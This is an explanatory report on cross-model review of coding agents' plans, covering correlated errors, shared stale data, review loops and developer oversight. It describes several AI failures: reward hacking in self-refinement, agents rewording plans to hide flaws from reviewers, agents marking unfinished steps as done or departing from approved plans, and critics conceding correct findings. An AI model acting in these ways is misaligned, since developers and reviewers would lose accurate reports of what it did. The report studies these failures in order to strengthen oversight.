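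About half of the faults affected more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others handled only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment. One explanation they considered is that compilers and tests remove individual slips and leave the mistakes that many people make. Similarly, the flaws that remain after an agent checks its own plan may be ones that other models would also miss.

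Avizienis and his former students objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of these faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a NASA-led study of 20 programs, written by a method close to the critics' own, also found that failures were not independent. They claimed only that extra versions may improve reliability less than the simple calculation suggests, not that extra versions are useless.

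### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. The agents ran on 23 models and wrote programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests, and 27 of those 48 never failed on a further million inputs. Two or more of the other 21 programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if their failures had been independent.

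The most common fault was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points lie almost in a line, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them. Programs from several agents had this fault, in all three languages. Another fault occurred because the specification didn't define how to measure an angle.

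Combining programs still helped, because voting removed the unusual faults, though it left the shared one. When Ron and colleagues had every possible group of three programs vote, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times.

All 11 Codex programs that passed the initial tests also passed the million tests that followed. Codex might therefore have been a good reviewer for a team whose agent had made the circle mistake, though an agent that gets a calculation right doesn't necessarily detect the error in another agent's plan.

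A larger study also found that mixing models helps only partly. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among three programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 27% for three programs from the same model. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary ones, and edge cases are often what a developer most wants a reviewer to think of.

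### How often do two models miss the same flaw?

Let *a* be the share of flaws that one model misses, *b* the share that the other misses, and *ρ* the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent. Then:

chance that both miss a flaw = *ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

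Suppose each model misses 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, both models miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of flaws. If the correlation between their misses, *ρ*, is 0.25, both miss 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 8% of flaws, twice as many.

The important figure for plan review is how often the reviewer misses flaws that the agent has also missed, since those are the flaws left in the plan. In this example, that rate is 8 ÷ 20 = 40%, even though the reviewer misses only 20% of flaws in general.

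The value of 0.25 comes from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether the same claims, drawn from five datasets, were true. On average, two models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims. Of those 13.3 points, 9.3 came from the models' individual error rates and 4.0 from the correlation between their errors.

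Choosing models from different families made little difference to how often both accepted a false claim. Gorbett and colleagues tested this mainly with probes, simple classifiers that read a judgement from a model's internal activity instead of its answer. With one kind of probe, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families, although the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With another kind, the share that both accepted was slightly higher for models from different families.

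The benefit of using a more different reviewer can disappear if that reviewer also misses more flaws. By the formula, if both models miss 20% of flaws, lowering *ρ* from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both miss from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the more different reviewer misses 26% of flaws, that share rises back to 9.8%.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard with 71 models, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did accurate models from different developers.

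The 60% leaves out the questions that only one model got wrong, so it can't be used as *ρ* in the formula. It is higher than 33% partly because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will be counted as sharing a mistake.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are after adjusting for accuracy. The adjustment matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions even if their mistakes were unrelated. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

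In the same study, models gave higher marks to other models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%). A reviewer from another company may therefore still overrate an agent's plan if the two models tend to make similar mistakes.

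If similarity has kept rising with capability, today's strongest models share more mistakes than the ones in these studies. But Nogueira and colleagues found that, on code, the stronger models' failures were the most distinct from those of other models. The two results may be compatible, because Goel and colleagues compared models of similar capability, while many of the pairs in the code study combined a strong model with a weak one. A strong model and a weak one fail different numbers of tests, which limits how closely their failures can match. A team that pairs two leading models is closer to the situation Goel and colleagues studied.

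Adding more reviewers doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

For two models, the result is 1.4. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never have been wrong together. The panel did no better than its best member. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, often on sentences that people disagreed about, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

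None of these four studies of shared judgements used plans. Their models answered questions or judged short statements, while a plan reviewer can open files and look for evidence. On the other hand, Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors correlate more when one model judges text that another has written. Song's experiment describes the overlap between the reviewers' findings, but it didn't test whether their errors were correlated. A correlation of 0.25 is therefore useful for illustration, but nobody knows the figure for Claude and GPT reviewing each other's plans.

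### When both models read the same wrong information

Two models can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same evidence. Both may read an ambiguous request or an outdated document. The agent may give the reviewer a list of the files it considers relevant. If the agent has overlooked a file, the reviewer will miss that file too unless it does its own search.

In the rate-limit example, suppose the repository has no deployment file, and its documentation describes an API that runs on one server. The company added three more servers last year, but nobody updated the documentation. Claude plans to count requests in the server's memory. Codex reads the same documentation and approves the plan, and neither model has reasoned badly.

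Shared evidence can strongly correlate the mistakes of two models that have nothing else in common. Suppose outdated documents hide 10% of flaws from both models, and each model independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each then misses 20% of flaws, as before, but both miss 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² = 11.1% instead of 4%, and the correlation is 0.44. Replacing either model with one from another family wouldn't help catch the hidden 10%.

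### Another model or another source?

*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two remedies directly. The agents proposed single actions, such as restarting a job, changing access rights or altering a database's structure. Each action went ahead only if two checks both judged it safe. This is closer to plan review than the question-answering studies are, because the checks came before anything had run.

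In one kind of task, an agent plans to upgrade a database, which requires someone's approval. That person has withdrawn the approval, but the agent's copy of the data still shows it. A checker that reads a copy from the same source will also find the approval in place.

Qwen3-4B, a small model, always did the first check, using data from the same source as the agent's. The second check used either Qwen again or Phi-4-mini, another small model, with data from either the same source or an independent copy. The table shows the percentage of unsafe proposals that both checks approved.

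| Second check | All unsafe proposals | Shared source outdated | Every source degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 74.2 | 91.5 | 87.4 |
| Different model, same source | 62.9 | 81.7 | 75.3 |
| Same model, independent source | 33.3 | 9.8 | 80.5 |
| Different model, independent source | 22.9 | 7.3 | 41.4 |

Giving the reviewer a different data source reduced unsafe approvals by 40.9 points, while using a different model as the reviewer reduced them by 11.3. When the shared source was outdated, a different model reading the same data still approved more than four in five unsafe actions. Most of the benefit of an independent source disappeared when that source had problems of its own.

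Even the 11.3 points overstate the benefit of using a different model, because Phi was mainly stricter. With only the shared source, Qwen approved 75.0% of unsafe proposals and rejected 12.1% of safe ones, for a Youden's J of 0.13. Phi approved 63.6% and rejected 31.4%, for a J of 0.05, so it was worse at distinguishing safe proposals from unsafe ones. With the independent source, Qwen's J rose to 0.36.

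Zheng and colleagues also replaced the models with simple programs whose own errors were independent by design. Sharing a data source was still enough to make two different programs fail together. They approved 65.9% of unsafe proposals when they shared the source, and 22.8% when one of them used the independent copy.

The size of the effect depends on how often sources are wrong, and the researchers chose the faults. Larger models might also notice signs that their data is old. Better evidence helps only if the reviewer can interpret it, and the effect disappeared in a further test with questions about financial tables. Qwen approved 17% of the unsafe answers when it read a corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one, while Phi rejected every answer.

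The agent must also act on the evidence. In 192 cases, the researchers showed the agent new data after an unsafe proposal and let it plan again. The new decisions were still unsafe 92.2% of the time with data from the same source and 69.8% of the time with independent data. A plan reviewer should therefore check the revised plan against the new evidence rather than assume the agent has used it.

### What does this mean for mistakes in plans?

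A different model has the best chance of helping when the mistake is a wrong belief about a library. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) studied software package names that models had made up. On average, 22% of the names invented by at least one model in a pair were invented by both. Models from the same family didn't always overlap more. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 shared 17.6% of their invented names, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared 34.2%.

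Models share some kinds of mistakes more often than others. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined made-up parts of packages for the programming language Rust. About 55% of the made-up modules came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other made-up parts. The study suggests that gaps in training data are a likely reason. If a library changed after both models' training ended, both will probably treat the old version as current.

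Both studies counted what models invent when they write code. A reviewer that would never invent a particular package name may still accept it in a plan. Looking the package up in its official registry, or trying the function, is more reliable than a second model's memory.

A second model can catch a plain misreading of the request if it has the user's original words, but it is less likely to help when the request has two reasonable meanings. The developer in the rate-limit example asked for 100 requests "a minute", and the agent planned to reset the counts every minute. A customer could then send 100 requests just before the reset and 100 just after it, for a total of 200 within a few seconds. The developer may not mind, or may have wanted no more than 100 in any 60 seconds.

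Resetting a counter is a common way to build such a limit, so both models may choose this meaning without considering the other. If the reviewer reads the request differently, the disagreement shows the developer that there is a choice to make. If both models agree, only the developer can correct them. Having the models discuss it might not help, since they can also reach a mistaken consensus that way (see "How should the exchange between agent and reviewer be run?").

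A second model helps least when the plan relies on an untested assumption about production. It can point out that the plan depends on the number of servers, but if the repository doesn't contain that number, someone has to query the live system or ask the person who runs it.

Asking a model about a claim and its opposite separately can sometimes reveal that it is guessing. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and this is clear even to someone who doesn't know the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues tested models this way. A developer could ask the reviewer in one session to confirm that the load balancer always sends a customer to the same server, and in another to confirm that it doesn't. If the reviewer agrees both times, its approval of that part of the plan is worthless. But a reviewer that is consistently wrong will pass this test. In the study, after a correction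 for the models' tendency to answer yes, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared, depending on the dataset.

An answer from the live system can also go out of date before the agent acts on it. Zheng and colleagues ran 36 trials in which another program changed the data after the last check. Every method that relied only on models' checks, including those that used an independent source, let through the same 12 unsafe actions. When the database checked all the conditions as part of making the change, it let through none. For a plan that the agent carries out days after someone approves it, the nearest equivalent is to make the check a step of the plan. Immediately before changing the code, the agent confirms how many servers are running, and stops if the number isn't the one the reviewer approved.

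## How should the exchange between agent and reviewer be run?

A plan can go ahead with a flaw that the reviewer has noticed. The reviewer may drop a correct finding when the agent argues back, the software may count a crashed review as an approval, or the developer may approve the plan without reading the findings. How a team runs the exchange affects how often this happens, but nearly all the evidence on how best to run it comes from finished code, security reports or small studies of developers.

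### When a critic gives in

In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) built up a review procedure one part at a time. Every role used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results don't come from using a second model family. In the full procedure, a reviewer examines the agent's work, and a critic then checks whether each finding is real and whether the reviewer missed anything. The reviewer and critic exchange messages until they agree. The agent edits its work only after that, and the new version gets a fresh review.

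The table compares this procedure with simpler ones and with MARS, an earlier method in which three reviewers work separately and a fourth combines their reports.

| Procedure | LiveCodeBench, tasks solved | Pull-request review, F1 | SWE-bench Verified, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 77% | – | 71.6% |
| Self-review | 77% | – | – |
| One reviewer | 77% | 0.495 | – |
| Two separate reviewers | 75% | 0.503 | – |
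| MARS | 82% | 0.501 | 72.6% |
| Reviewer and critic | 87% | 0.457 | 75.2% |
| Reviewer and critic who must cite code | – | 0.533 | – |

On the 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, adding one reviewer made no difference, but with both a reviewer and a critic, the agent solved about ten more. Some of that gain may come from extra revision, because the agent revised its code only once with one reviewer but could revise it several times with the critic. Qiu and Gill didn't test a single reviewer with the same number of revisions.

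The critic made results worse on 100 real pull requests (proposed code changes that other developers review before merging them). In this test, the models only wrote reviews, and a judge model compared their findings with those of human reviewers. In one case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic raised a real bug. The reviewer replied with a confident argument that cited no code, the critic conceded, and the final review left out the bug. In another case, the critic accepted the reviewer's vague concerns and added one of its own, and the judge considered three of the five resulting comments fabricated.

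Qiu and Gill then changed only the prompts. A critic that disagreed with a finding now had to cite code that contradicted it or label its objection a doubt. The reviewer had to answer a doubt by citing code that confirmed or refuted the finding. This raised the F1 score from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested. However, they found the problem and tested the fix on the same 100 pull requests, and the final score is only about 0.03 above that of two separate reviewers. The results are better evidence for requiring citations than for adding a critic.

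The same rule is easy to apply to plans. In the rate-limit example, the agent might answer that a shared counter would be "over-engineering for a simple deployment". The agent cites no evidence for this, so the finding should stand until somebody checks the deployment file.

### Did the experiment test plan review?

In the SWE-bench Verified runs, the agent first wrote a plan that stated the cause of the bug, the proposed fix, the rejected alternatives, the risks and the files to change. The reviewer and critic could exchange up to five rounds of messages about each version of the plan, and the agent had to finish this plan review before it edited any code. The reviewer and critic then reviewed the code in the same way.

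The full procedure solved 18 more of the 500 tasks (3.6 points) than Claude Code without review. But the unreviewed agent wasn't told to write a plan either, so the gain combines the effects of writing a plan, reviewing it and reviewing the code. Qiu and Gill didn't include a run with only the code review, which would have separated these effects. They estimated that each full run took more than 300 hours. They also used the earlier prompts, which lacked the rule about citing code.

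One of the failures began during plan review. The task was to add a header-row option to the table-writing code in Astropy, an astronomy library. Without review, Claude Code made a 24-line change that passed the hidden tests. In the reviewed run, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately. The critic didn't object that this was outside the request. The agent then added a new reading function and removed an existing setting, and the change failed.

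Agents don't reliably resist bad advice on their own. *COBALT* (2026) found that even recent models can abandon correct programs to satisfy incorrect test cases. The false alarms in BOBA-Bench did little damage, but they never told the agent what to change. An agent has some protection if it can cite the user's request against a finding. Qiu and Gill also suggest adding a critic that checks scope, but they haven't tested it.

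### The flaw that ten reviewers confirmed

Many reviewers can also agree and be wrong. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a month-long search for security flaws with language-model agents. More than 80 agents took part in the first search of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They wrongly reported that an attacker could learn about an encrypted message by sending altered copies and watching how the software responded. Agarwal writes in places that all the agents endorsed this flaw, but the detailed account says that ten dedicated reviewers explicitly and unanimously confirmed it.

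A new session then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. If the flaw had existed, the software would have given the attacker different responses in two of them. The responses were the same, so the flaw did not exist. Every reviewer had assumed that a message with valid padding (filler added before encryption) would yield the real key. That is true of the original message but not of the altered copies an attacker would send.

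The agents were also wrong when they unanimously dismissed a flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to need 174 MB of data. Another agent, told to look for ways to exploit the flaw, found a 4.8 KB trigger, and the flaw now has an official security identifier.

The nine judges in Kohli's experiment were right about 91% of the time when they all agreed, so Agarwal goes too far in concluding that unanimity shouldn't raise confidence by itself. A few memorable cases from one person's project can't show how often unanimous reviewers are wrong, but they do show that adding reviewers is a poor substitute for a test that can settle the question.

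After the OpenSSL failure, Agarwal required such a test for every security flaw before reporting it. Some reviewers also received only the claim, so that the argument for it couldn't persuade them. A team could do the same with a disputed finding about a plan by giving a fresh session only the sentence "this design permits 400 requests a minute" and access to the repository. Agarwal didn't measure how much each of these steps contributed.

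The reviewers in that project also had instructions to disprove each claim, which suits a search where most claims are false. They rejected about 79% of roughly 171 suspected flaws. Most statements in a coding agent's plan are probably true, so a plan reviewer with the same instructions could wrongly reject many of them.

### Why does "repeat until approved" reward agreement?

A loop that runs until the reviewer approves needs only one approval, and a mistaken one ends it just as well as a correct one. Suppose the agent keeps rewording a flawed plan without fixing it, and the reviewer has a 20% chance of wrongly approving each version. If the rounds are independent, then:

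chance of approval within *k* rounds = 1 − 0.8^*k*

That is 20% after one round, 67% after five and 83% after eight. The limit is five rounds in the Codex loop and eight in the community gate, both described at the start.

Real rounds aren't independent, so the true figures could be lower or higher than these. Mahmud's reviewers nearly always repeated their answer when asked the same question again, so an unchanged plan would probably get the same verdict. But each time the agent rewords the plan, the reviewer gets a new text, usually with a claim that the earlier complaints have been dealt with.

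The agent also learns from each review which sentences the reviewer objects to. It can then fix the flaw or remove the sentence that revealed it. In the rate-limit example, step 2 is to count requests "in the server's memory". If the agent shortens this to "count each customer's requests", the plan no longer shows the flaw, but the agent may still write the same code. A reviewer should therefore ask how the new version solves the problem, and treat a missing detail as an open issue.

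*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studied a similar loop with essays. One model wrote each essay and, with a different prompt, graded it and suggested changes, while people graded the essays by the same criteria. Macedo's summary in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) is that the model's score rises while the real quality stalls or falls. The writer and grader were the same model and shared a conversation, so a separate reviewer's score may be harder to raise without improving the work.

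### Do more rounds find more flaws?

Repeated review can also produce more false findings. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) used the same 30 pieces and 150 planted errors as the comparison of Claude and GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each piece in a fresh session and asked questions about it. A second session answered for the author, and a third, which could see the questions and answers, reviewed the piece again.

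| Average per piece | One review | Two reviews with questions and answers | Two separate reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found, out of 5 | 2.64 | 3.03 | 3.10 |
| False findings | 5.23 | 8.47 | 9.70 |
| F1 | 0.376 | 0.303 | 0.263 |

With questions and answers, the second review added about nine false findings for each new planted error it found. It found no new planted errors in half of the pieces. Song used a revised matching program, so these F1 scores aren't comparable with those given earlier for the same pieces.

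However, nobody corrected the pieces between the two reviews, and the second reviewer was told to find errors the first had missed. A revised plan contains new text and sometimes new flaws, such as the two servers that overwrite each other's counts. The experiment is therefore a good reason not to review an unchanged plan twice, but it doesn't show that checking a revised plan is useless.

Song also noticed that reviewers who saw the author's answers began to criticise the answers instead of the piece. In one trial run, three of the four new findings were criticisms of the answers. Telling the reviewer not to criticise them lowered the average number of false findings only from 11.4 to 10.5. The Codex loop could have the same problem if Codex checks only Claude's list of changes and never rereads the plan.

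### What should happen when the rounds run out?

Limiting the number of review rounds caps the cost and gives a flawed plan fewer chances to be approved. The limit works only if reaching it doesn't count as approval. Macedo recommends that every loop have named endings, such as success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled and out of budget, and that it never treat an error or an exhausted budget as success. Macedo examined 50 published agent loops and found that 74% named their endings, but didn't test whether those loops work better.

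*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) points out that a fixed limit on rounds can't detect when successive rounds express the same thing. It proposes stopping once the meaning of the answer has barely changed for several rounds. This would save money, but a plan can also stop changing while it still contains a mistake. If the reviewer still objects at that point, the models have probably reached a disagreement that they can't resolve.

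Sending that disagreement to the developer lets the loop end without either model changing its position. As in the UT Austin protocol, the developer should receive only the point in dispute. For the rate limit, the message might read: "The reviewer says the limit becomes 400 because four servers run. The agent says the load balancer sends each customer to the same server. Neither can see the load balancer's settings." Someone who knows the system could answer this in a minute.

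Escalating a question to a person stops the work if nobody is available to answer. An agent running overnight could continue with the parts of the plan that don't depend on the answer, if it can identify them.

No experiment seems to have compared different limits for plan review. Given Song's results, one full review followed by a check of the revised plan is a reasonable starting point. Further rounds are easier to justify when the last one found a new problem supported by evidence.

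### Should a reviewer be able to block the plan?

*ExecuGraph* (Deekshith, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of six agents that plan, write, review and test short programs. During early development, a confidently wrong reviewer blocked correct code. The researchers then made the reviewer advisory, so that only the test results determined whether the system accepted a program.

Their later experiment can't show whether the advice was useful. The system solved 76.7% of 30 textbook problems both with and without the reviewer. But according to the published algorithm, the agent that writes the code receives only the problem, the plan and any error messages, so removing the review could hardly have changed the score. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters in the main tests.

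Deekshith and colleagues also cite JudgeSense, a benchmark of thirteen models that act as judges. When researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the judges changed between 8.5% and 61.3% of their verdicts on coherence, depending on the model. The two papers share an author, so this isn't independent support, and the judges weren't assessing whether code works. BOBA-Bench gives a better reason to distrust a blocking reviewer, because the strictest models rejected more than half of the sound code.

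OpenAI's plugin for using Codex inside Claude Code includes an optional review gate. According to the blog Remote OpenClaw, Codex reviews Claude's response when Claude is about to stop, and Claude can't stop until it has addressed any issues. OpenAI warns that this can create a long loop between the two models and quickly drain the user's allowance. The blog recommends the gate only for sessions that the user plans to watch closely.

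ExecuGraph could make its reviewer advisory because the decision rested on tests. A plan has no such tests, so an advisory review leaves the decision with the agent unless a person reads the review. A team could let the reviewer block a step only if the step is hard to undo, such as deleting records or changing a public interface, and the reviewer cites evidence for its finding. For those steps, a needless delay usually matters less than a missed mistake. For steps the agent can easily reverse, advice is probably enough. Macedo similarly recommends requiring human approval before irreversible actions. In that survey, 36% of the 50 loops required human approval, mostly for destructive, financial or external actions.

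### Reviews that didn't really happen

Software can record a review as complete even if the reviewer never received the whole plan. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026) reports three mistakes of this kind in OpenTerminalAgent, a program Xu develops that lets agents from different companies review each other.

- The reviewer received only part of its input but still replied. In tests, the old version counted the review as complete whether the reviewer had received 1% of the text or all but one character.
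- Someone cancelled the review after the program had read the reviewer's output but before the reviewer's process had closed.
- The reviewer's process reported a failure after producing a well-formed verdict.

The researchers found the third mistake while collecting data for another study. They hadn't recorded whether each reviewer's process had ended normally, so they couldn't tell which of their 25 observations the mistake had affected. They set all 25 aside and started again.

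These mistakes are dangerous for plan review because part of a flawed plan can look sound. If the rate-limit plan breaks off after step 1, the reviewer sees only a function that runs after the login check, which is fine. It could reasonably approve the plan without having seen the flawed step.

Xu and Chen now count a review only if the reviewer received the full input, finished normally within its time limit and returned a usable verdict, and they record the evidence for each condition. When they repeated the tests, the repairs worked in the cases they tried. The study can't show how common such failures are in other tools, but the checks take little effort and don't depend on a model's judgement. For plans, the record should also identify the version the reviewer read, so that an approval of version 2 can't be mistaken for an approval of version 3.

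To test whether reviewers could change files, the researchers also told Codex to write to a repository where it had read-only access. It tried in all five trials and failed each time. A read-only setting is therefore safer than an instruction not to edit.

In a pilot that reviewed 20 finished answers to questions about one codebase, eight of the 20 reviews contained a finding that would have substantially improved the answer, according to a single Claude model that judged each finding once. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 64%. The answers weren't revised after review, so the pilot doesn't show that any work improved.

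### Do developers read the plans they approve?

Many tools rely on the developer to catch what the models miss, but developers often read plans quickly. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten people who work with coding agents, nine of them at large software companies. Six described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or going straight through the review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the change or expected to inspect the result.

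One interviewee spent less than five minutes on a plan but later read the code line by line. Another skipped a section that would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. A third was so used to confirming the agent's requests that the response was "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". The study can't show how common these habits are because it includes only ten interviews and the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts.

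Skimming a plan can be sensible when the change is small and the developer will read the code anyway. Skimming is riskier when the developer skips the code because the plan looked fine, as one interviewee mostly did.

The researchers then built Waypoint, an editor extension that makes plans easier to review. It shows the evidence for each assumption in the plan, or states that there is none. It also makes unusual decisions stand out, keeps technical detail collapsed, and lets the developer comment on any passage. Sixteen developers each planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the normal planning mode of Claude Code or Codex.

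Review and revision took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 without it. With Waypoint, developers asked for tests or other evidence 20 times, compared with 6 in the normal mode, and corrected or added to the required behaviour 15 times, compared with 7. They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan by itself. Yet they did no better on a short quiz about the plan and the code, so some of their extra confidence may not have come from better understanding.

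No second model took part in this study. A model reviewer could point the developer to the doubtful assumptions, much as Waypoint does, but the developer might also skip reading a plan that another model has approved. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is stronger.

### Does the agent have to follow an approved plan?

Agents often depart from their plans, and a developer's approval doesn't prevent this. One interviewee had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave some of them out. Felder and colleagues measured this by having agents carry out all 32 approved plans without supervision and tracking 51 commitments that the developers had added during review, such as keeping deleted bookmarks for 30 days.

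The agents kept 42 of 51 commitments. They kept 31 of 33 with Waypoint, which makes the agent record evidence for each check it marks as complete, and 11 of 18 in the normal mode. The comparison is rough because the developers had asked for different things in the two conditions. Six of the seven commitments broken in the normal mode concerned testing, final checks or delivering the work in stages, which are easy to overlook because the feature can work without them.

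Every implementation, including 16 that agents produced without a plan, passed all the tests the researchers wrote for the two features. The tests covered only part of the work, so one implementation passed even though the agent stopped after the server code and never built the planned web and mobile screens. These results show no benefit from planning on basic correctness, but they do show why someone should compare the finished work with the plan.

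After the agent finishes, the reviewer could make that comparison by looking for each approved commitment in the code. This would be more precise than a general code review, because the reviewer would know what to look for. It should check the code and not only the agent's record, since an agent can mark a step as done without doing it. If the agent had a good reason to depart from the plan, it should state that reason so the developer can decide whether the approval still applies.

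### When is a review worth the cost and delay?

Anthropic and GitHub recommend consulting another model at similar moments. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* recommends doing so before committing to an approach, when the same error keeps coming back, and before declaring a task complete. The checkpoints in GitHub's Rubber Duck also include the plan. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* adds that the method suits long tasks in which most steps are mechanical but a very good plan is crucial. The people interviewed for Waypoint similarly planned more carefully for large features, unfamiliar systems and sensitive components, and often sent small changes directly to the agent.

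Reviewing everything can be expensive. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu and Gill's procedure solved 3.6 more tasks in every 100 than Claude Code alone, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. Over 100 tasks, the extra tokens would be enough for about 350 more unreviewed attempts, or about 97 for each additional success. If one attempt costs $1, each additional success costs about $97. That could be worth paying for a change that would otherwise take a developer half a day to repair, but not for a change to a label. Reviewing only the plan would cost less, but how much of the gain comes from plan review is unknown. The critics with a sandbox, described earlier, added far less to the cost of code review.

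The delay matters less if the developer would have stopped to read the plan anyway. In Xu and Chen's pilot, the typical review took 25 seconds when Codex reviewed Claude and just under two minutes when Claude reviewed Codex. Handling the findings can take longer than waiting for them, especially if many are false.

Someone also has to decide which plans need a review. Qiu and Gill suggest calling the reviewer only when the agent is uncertain or the change affects high-risk code. The agent's own uncertainty is a weak signal, because the most harmful mistakes may be the ones it is sure about. The agent that planned to count requests in memory had no doubts about the number of servers because it never considered how many there were. A fixed rule requiring review of any change to code that runs on every request would have sent its plan to the reviewer. Other sensible triggers are changes to databases,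 access rights or public interfaces, and claims about systems outside the repository.

Xu and Chen are testing whether a small model can use basic information, such as the kind of task, its length and whether errors occurred, to decide when to skip a review. Every answer still gets a review during the test, and the software records which ones the small model would have skipped, so the researchers can count how many important findings it would have missed. By 7 October 2026, they had only eight usable cases since the restart and no result to report. A team could test its own rule for skipping plan reviews the same way, by reviewing every plan for a few weeks and counting the useful findings in those that the rule would have let through.
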